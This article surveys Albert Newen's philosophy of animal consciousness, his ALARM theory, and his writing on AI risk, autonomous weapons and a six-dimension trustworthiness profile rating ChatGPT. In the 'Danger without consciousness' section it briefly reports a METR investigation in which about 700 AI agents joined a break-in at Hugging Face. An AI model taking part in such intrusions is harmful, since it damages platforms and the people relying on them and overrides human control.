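| Dimension | Evidence in octopuses |
|---|---|
| Richness of perception | Sharp eyesight, though probably without colour; suckers that taste what they touch |
| Richness of evaluation | They avoid a place where they received a painful injection and come to prefer one where an anaesthetic relieved it |
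| Unity at a time | In doubt, since most of their neurons are in the arms |
| Continuity over time | They learn well, but the best evidence of memory for particular past events comes from their relatives, the cuttlefish |
| Sense of self | No convincing sign that they recognise themselves in a mirror |

A magpie may do better than an octopus on the mirror test but worse on touch, and there is no obvious way to combine such results to decide which is "more conscious". A profile of these abilities also can't settle whether an animal is conscious at all, because a brain could in principle process rich visual information without any experience. Dung and Newen respond by sorting indicators of consciousness into strong and weak ones. People will probably keep disagreeing about which indicators are strong, because the answer depends partly on what they take consciousness to be.

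Newen has since taken a similar approach to animal empathy, dividing it into several dimensions. This lets researchers credit an animal with one component of empathy without deciding whether it has the others. For example, rats will often free a trapped cagemate, which suggests that the other rat's distress affects them, or perhaps only that they want company. Neither explanation requires them to understand what the other rat feels or why.

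### The ALARM theory of consciousness

Newen's theory with Carlos Montemayor, a philosopher at San Francisco State University, is about what consciousness is for. They published it in 2023 and extended it in 2025 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. The subject is phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience as it feels to the one who has it. Newen and Montemayor, in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, distinguish:

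- **Basic arousal**, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic feelings without focused attention. Its function is to alarm the body when survival is at risk.
- **General alertness**, the everyday wakefulness in which one can concentrate on one signal out of several. It makes flexible learning and decisions possible.
- **Reflexive consciousness**, an awareness of one's own beliefs, desires and feelings or of another's. It allows long-term planning that takes those states into account.

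They illustrate all three with the example of a person holding a very hot plate. Basic arousal would make him drop it. With general alertness he can hold on, because he sees that he might burn someone else or lose his job if he drops it. With reflexive consciousness he may hold on just because he wants people to admire how much pain he can stand.

Newen and Montemayor start with how the body regulates itself. In warm weather, people sweat, which keeps their temperature within bounds. Sweating works too slowly to help in a sudden fire, when the body needs to stop everything else and escape. They grant that this escape could happen without consciousness, since a hand leaves a hot stove before the pain begins. They think the pain is useful afterwards, because it keeps the hand away from the stove and makes the person rest it while it heals. Pain also lets a person learn from a single occasion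 to avoid anything else that hurts.

For the first two phenomena, Ruhr University Bochum's *The alarm theory of consciousness* cites two animal studies as the main evidence. A team at the University of Wisconsin anaesthetised macaques and stimulated the central lateral thalamus, a region deep in the brain. The animals woke up, then lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. While awake, they reacted to pain and to things they saw but could not do learning tasks. In the other study, mice learned to respond to either a sound or a light, depending on a third signal. According to Newen, this shows focused attention and therefore general alertness.

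Newen and Montemayor also claim that basic arousal does not need the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which most leading theories treat as essential. The macaques are poor evidence for this because their cortices were intact, and the title of the original study refers to the thalamus controlling the cortex. The 2025 paper has more relevant cases. Cats without a cortex could still find their way around and solve a visual task in a maze, and children born with almost no cortex seem to show comfort and distress, although many of these children keep some remnants of cortex.

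The evidence for reflexive consciousness in animals comes from mirror tests and a memory experiment. Monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either try to pick it out from four pictures for a large reward or decline the test for a small one. They declined more often after long delays, as if they knew they had forgotten. The paper calls them chimpanzees in places, but the original study used rhesus monkeys. In 2023 Newen wrote that how far animals have reflexive consciousness was an open question. By 2025 he and Montemayor were arguing that some animals have it.

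They treat reflexive consciousness as general alertness directed at a new content, one's own mind or someone else's, rather than as a third level of experience. One reason they give is that thinking about one's own mind and thinking about other people's minds activate overlapping parts of the brain. They cite the 2001 brain-scanning study for this, although that study had emphasised the differences.

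The theory replaces a single notion of consciousness with several forms. The later forms build on the earlier ones, so there should be no creature with general alertness but no basic arousal. This distinguishes the theory from a profile, in which an animal can score high on any dimension and low on any other. The theory is closer to the division between feeling and judgement than to the ten dimensions of the work with Dung.

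The most serious challenge comes from higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the creature is in some way aware of being in it. David Rosenthal, who defends such a theory, distinguishes being awake, which is obviously useful, from having conscious states. He finds no credible function for the consciousness of particular states and thinks it probably arose as a by-product of other processes. On this view, the cats and the stimulated macaques were awake and responsive, but nothing they did shows that they had conscious pain.

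Newen and Montemayor answer that higher-order theories overlook the oldest function of consciousness, and they point to the lasting benefits of pain. But an unconscious signal that lasted as long as the injury might keep the hand off the stove just as well. They also mention that people who cannot feel pain tend to die young. In the best-known form of that condition, however, the nerves fail to transmit the warning signal, so these people lack both the signal and the feeling, and it is impossible to tell from their injuries which one would have protected them.

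## Writing on artificial agents, 2018 to 2026

The earliest text on AI that Ruhr University Bochum lists among Newen's articles and statements appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 23 August 2018. In it, Newen disputes a claim by Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, that AI does not endanger humanity as long as machines are not conscious.

### Danger without consciousness

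Gabriel explained his reasons for this claim in *Der Sinn des Denkens* ("The Meaning of Thought"), published the same year. He argues that thinking is a sense, like sight or hearing, and that only living things have it. An AI program is a model of human thinking, and a model need not share the properties of what it models, just as a map of the Alps isn't steep. A program therefore has no needs and no interest in how anything turns out, so it is hard to see why it would turn against anyone. On this view, any danger comes from the people who build and use such programs.

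This is a good reply to films in which a computer wakes up and decides to kill its makers, but a weaker one to the worry that a machine might do harm while effectively pursuing a goal. A chess program doesn't want to win in the sense that a person does, but it will still take an opponent's queen. Newen's other work gives him a similar reason to disagree with Gabriel, since his group explains behaviour by mental representations and allows that robots could have them. If a drone's software represents a hospital as a barracks, the drone may attack the hospital whether or not it feels anything.

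METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) documented a real case of harm by AI agents. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gabriel could answer that the danger still came from people, who built those agents and gave them their task. But people would also have built any conscious machine, so under this answer consciousness no longer has a special role.

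Gabriel has since turned to what AI could do for ethics. In Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, he explains why he thinks AI can improve people's moral judgement and what its limits should be. This is compatible with his older view, because people can get good advice from something that has no experiences, such as a book.

Newen also discussed autonomous weapons on the Swiss radio station SRF 2 Kultur and wrote a statement titled "Was KI über unsere Intelligenz lehrt" ("What AI Teaches Us About Our Intelligence"). The university gives no date for either, but it lists such items roughly from newest to oldest, which would put both between 2018 and 2021.

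An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one, which raises the question of who is to blame when it kills the wrong person. Newen's 2003 project treated consciousness of one's own desires and beliefs as a condition of responsible action. If that is right, a weapon without such consciousness cannot be responsible, and the blame must fall on the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer, or on nobody. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may well fall on nobody, because none of these people can fully control or predict what the weapon will do, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

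### INTERACT! and the workshops on consciousness

From 2021 to 2024, Newen belonged to INTERACT!, a Bochum research network on new forms of social interaction with intelligent systems. Its members studied how everyday life changes when people deal with chatbots and robot colleagues as well as with one another. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia funded the network with two million euros, and Tobias Schlicht was its spokesperson. Newen was one of three philosophers in the team, with Schlicht and Eva Weber-Guskar. The team also included Nikol Rummel from educational science, Anna Tuschling from media science and Matthias Weiß from economics.

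Newen's theory of person models applies naturally to artificial agents. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening will probably learn its tone and opinions and come to expect friendliness, as she would with a new acquaintance. But her model of the chatbot may fail in a way that models of people rarely do, because the company can replace the system overnight and keep the name.

In June 2023, Newen and Wanja Wiese, a Bochum philosopher who works on consciousness, held a two-day workshop on consciousness in humans, animals and artificial systems. The keynote speakers listed in Ruhr University Bochum's *ICA 2023* include Eva Jablonka, who works on the evolution of consciousness, and the philosophers Michael Tye and Henry Shevlin. The organisers prioritised talks covering both animals and machines.

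The comparison makes sense because researchers can't simply rely on what the subject tells them in either case. But behaviour is better evidence in animals. If an octopus tends a wound, this is some reason to think the wound hurts, since the octopus can't have learned the behaviour from descriptions of pain. A chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would probably describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. The ALARM theory implies another difference, since it traces consciousness back to an alarm that protects a living body, which a chatbot lacks.

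Newen and Wiese organised a second workshop in June 2025, on artificial consciousness alone, according to Wiese's *Final Call for Registration* (2025). Some speakers doubted that consciousness was the most important question. The programme in Ruhr University Bochum's *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness 2025* includes a talk by Joanna Bryson on when artificial consciousness is unimportant and one by François Kammerer on what else could give an AI system moral significance.

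Patrick Butlin, another speaker, had proposed with colleagues in 2023 to take the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness, work out which features each requires, and look for those features in AI systems. As a working hypothesis, they assume that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware.

Schlicht questioned that assumption in Prague about a week after the workshop. In *Assessment or Attribution of Consciousness in AI Systems?* (2025), he distinguishes two ideas that people easily confuse. The first is that several materials can do the same job, as steel and ceramic both make good knives. The second is that the material makes no difference at all, as in chess, which people can play with wooden pieces or by post. The assumption requires the second, stronger idea, and Schlicht argues that the evidence does not support it. If he is right, a system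 could have every feature on the list and still not be conscious.

### Six dimensions of trustworthiness

Newen's most detailed work on AI is "Trust and Uncertainties", by Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen. It appeared online in the philosophy journal *Topoi* on 14 November 2025. Its theory does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. Carina Newen and Müller are computer scientists at TU Dortmund University, where Müller was the main supervisor of her doctoral work. Her 2025 dissertation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning*, presents the theory in a chapter based on the paper.

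The paper starts from a minimal definition of trust. A person trusts something only if she relies on it for help that is essential to one of her goals, expects to get that help, and is at least disposed to notice the risk that she won't. What she trusts must also be able to behave in more than one way. This condition excludes a hammer, because the user fully determines what it does, but allows a parliament. An ordinary car is a borderline case.

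They want to know when trust is warranted rather than when people happen to feel it. They therefore set aside the user's personality and the task, and assume a user who is reasonably well informed and not heavily biased. That leaves the properties of the system, which they sort into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the authors rate |
|---|---|
| Objective functionality | Whether the system can do its job; whether anyone checks this over the long term |
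| Transparency | Familiarity from everyday use; reputation; independent reports; how well people can explain the way it works |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty in the data, in the model, from chance and from outside interference |
| Embodiment | Whether the system is physical or virtual |
| Immediacy behaviours | Whether users feel in control; whether the system responds socially |
| Commitment | Whether the system safeguards the other five; legal responsibility; whether it is set up to give the expected support |

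They took four of these, some under other names, from a 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, and added uncertainty and commitment. In a survey of 45 papers on trust in AI, they found no general account that included measuring uncertainty.

Computer scientists divide uncertainty into two main kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a skin cancer detection program's results may be uncertain for dark skin because its training data included few pictures of it, and more pictures would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise, as with the roll of a die, and more data does not remove it. The paper also covers uncertainty from outside influences, such as deliberate attacks on the system.

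Comments by Müller, Carina Newen and Albert Newen in TU Dortmund University's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* suggest what each field contributed. Müller discusses transparency, saying that AI beats any human at chess but its processes are a black box. Carina Newen discusses data, pointing out that companies already use AI to pre-sort job applications and that these systems perpetuate the biases in their training data. Albert Newen discusses invented answers and promises. The theory takes the form of a profile with several dimensions, which he also used in his work on animal minds.

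### Rating cars, chatbots and doctors

The authors rate each feature as low (0), intermediate (2) or high (4). A system's score on each dimension is the average of its feature ratings, and the six scores make up its trustworthiness profile. The table below summarises their assessments of an ordinary car and ChatGPT. The entry for a doctor is an illustration, which they do not rate. They mention doctors only to argue that patients trust in a doctor's professional duty and do not need to count on her goodwill.

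| Dimension | Ordinary car | ChatGPT | Doctor (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective functionality | High, with regular inspections | Very good at producing text, but no long-term control | High, with exams and licensing |
| Transparency | High | Familiar, but cannot be explained | Mixed; she can give reasons, but few patients can check them |
| Uncertainty quantification | No relevant uncertainty | Hidden from ordinary users; open to attack | Intermediate; she can say how sure she is |
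| Embodiment | Physical | Virtual | Physical |
| Immediacy behaviours | Strong feeling of control, no social response | No feeling of control, but responds socially | Responds socially; the patient can refuse treatment |
| Commitment | High, with warning lights and insurance | Lacking on all three features | High, with professional duties and liability |

The transparency score is an average, so it can hide the most important differences between systems. If someone rates ChatGPT 4 for familiarity, 2 each for reputation and independent reports, and 0 for explainability, its score is 2. A system rated 2 on all four features gets the same score, even though people can at least partly explain how it works. The individual ratings are therefore more informative than the profile, and anyone using the method should publish both.

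The dimension of uncertainty also combines two things, how uncertain a system is and how well anyone has measured that uncertainty. A weather forecast may be very uncertain, but people know how far to rely on it if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A parliament gets an intermediate rating because its data are incomplete, which concerns the amount of uncertainty, while ChatGPT is rated badly partly because it does not show users its uncertainty, which concerns the measurement. A system that accurately reports high uncertainty could be rated well or badly, depending on which of these the rater has in mind.

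A more serious problem is that embodiment and immediacy behaviours seem to belong to the psychology the authors set aside. They include embodiment because people tend to trust physical things more, and control because people who feel in control are more inclined to trust. They call the relevant feature an *illusion* of control, which may explain why drivers trust their cars but doesn't give them a reason to. ChatGPT's social responsiveness likewise counts in its favour, although they warn that it creates the illusion of a partner with real understanding. The theory would be more consistent if it kept only the other four dimensions, or treated these two as warnings that people may trust a system too much.

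A profile also needs a date and the name of a particular model. The authors wrote that ChatGPT could do mathematical proofs only to some degree, and AI has since proved long-open theorems. Models also differ widely in how often they invent answers. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...". Artificial Analysis (late October 2026) had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

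These rates do not show how many questions a model can answer correctly. If one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 30 and declines the rest, it makes about 18 errors. A model that answers only 40 correctly but gives wrong answers to 4% of the other 60 makes two or three. The first model is more useful to someone who can check its answers, and the second is safer for someone who can't.

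The authors hope their profiles will help certify AI systems. An experiment with 453 participants, led by Magdalena Wischnewski with contributions from Müller and Carina Newen, suggests that a certificate alone may do little to increase trust. Seals of trust generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system, but trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

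### Promises from a chatbot

Albert Newen told TU Dortmund University that AI can be a helpful source of information if people use it critically. But he called it dangerous to form interpersonal trust with a chatbot, "because the system has no obligation to the user who trusts it". In *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, Isaac (2025) similarly separates epistemic trust in AI from moral trust.

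Newen's argument depends on what an obligation is. The philosopher Katherine Hawley held that to trust someone is to rely on her to fulfil a commitment, and that only people can have commitments. The *Topoi* authors accept the link with commitment but reject the restriction to people. A democratic state is committed to free elections, they argue, and citizens whose rights it violates sue the state rather than individual officials. They then define an "objective commitment" that involves no feelings. To be fully committed to helping a person with a goal, an AI system must meet three conditions:

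- It can recognise what the person wants and that she needs help, and it monitors how well it does on the other five dimensions.
- It is legally responsible for what it does, directly or indirectly.
- Its design makes it give the expected help with high priority, even when circumstances change.

They find that, by this standard, ChatGPT has no commitment to tell the truth, has no legal responsibility, and cannot keep a promise such as one to meet someone.

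Trust can be safe even when the trusted party has no obligations. Few people would say that a guide dog has obligations, but a blind man may trust it with his life, and he is usually right to because it is well trained. Such trust becomes dangerous when the system is also unreliable or when people stop checking it. Interpersonal trust often stops people from checking, since we don't normally ask a friend for evidence. An obligation also gives people some protection when the other party's interests change. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, restricted erotic conversations, and many users felt that they had lost someone they knew. A human partner can leave too, but usually owes the other person an explanation.

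Weber-Guskar, Newen's colleague in INTERACT!, is less worried. In "How to Feel About Emotionalized Artificial Intelligence?" (2021), she argues that objections to emotional relationships with machines, such as that the machine cannot return the feeling, are weaker than they first seem. Her paper is about emotional attachment, though, and a person can be attached to a chatbot without believing what it says.

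Under the paper's definition, the danger also depends on current design and law, which can change. The second condition allows for indirect legal responsibility, and there are already cases of this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. AI assistants can now send emails and make purchases, so they can keep some promises. Newen's warning is right about a chatbot that nobody is responsible for, but it would be much weaker for an assistant that met all three conditions, even if it felt nothing.

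### Whether AI can be trustworthy at all

Mark Ryan, in "In AI We Trust" (2020), denies that people can genuinely trust AI. If trust is only a judgment that something will probably perform well, then people can trust AI, but Ryan considers this mere reliance. He argues that genuine trust requires the trusted party either to act from goodwill or to be answerable for what it does, and that AI systems meet neither requirement. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI takes responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, in "Keep trusting!" (2023), defend the notion of trustworthy AI but acknowledge that a purely epistemic account of trust can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from reliable AI, and that critics say an account requiring goodwill makes the phrase "trustworthy AI" a category mistake.

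Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, in "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" (2023), try to avoid both problems. They take trustworthiness to be a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that obligations can come from a function, without any promise. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood. Likewise, a program for finding tumours ought to find tumours, and is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so.

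The *Topoi* paper agrees with Ryan that today's chatbots lack commitments, and with Simion and Kelp that something other than a person could have them. How well ChatGPT does depends largely on what one takes its function to be. A fluent invention fulfils the function of producing plausible text but fails at informing people. The paper assumes the first function when it rates ChatGPT's functionality and the second when it rates ChatGPT's commitment. Simion and Kelp's view gives good reason to assume the second throughout, since companies keep developing chatbots largely because people find the answers useful.

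But an obligation that comes from a function is not owed to anyone. A heart that stops has failed to do what it should, but it has not wronged its owner. Simion and Kelp can therefore be right that a chatbot could be a trustworthy source of information, while Newen is right that its users should not treat it as someone who owes them something. Ryan's objection is strongest against trust that treats the chatbot this way. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions, and *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to different worldviews.

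All of these accounts have to allow for a system that deserves trust for some purposes and not for others. A chatbot may be good enough for a soup recipe but not for the dose of a medicine. The *Topoi* profile deliberately leaves out the task, which makes it easier to compare a car with a parliament but harder to decide whether to rely on either. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) includes the setting in its profiles for AI agents that write software. Each profile combines the scenario, how one party relies on another, and the properties that need evidence in that setting. This seems more useful to someone choosing a tool, but it gives up the broad comparison that the *Topoi* profile is meant to allow.

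Newen's newest listed papers are about memory in depression and about animal empathy. PhilPeople also lists among his events a conference on philosophical issues in neural computation, held in Bochum in June 2026.
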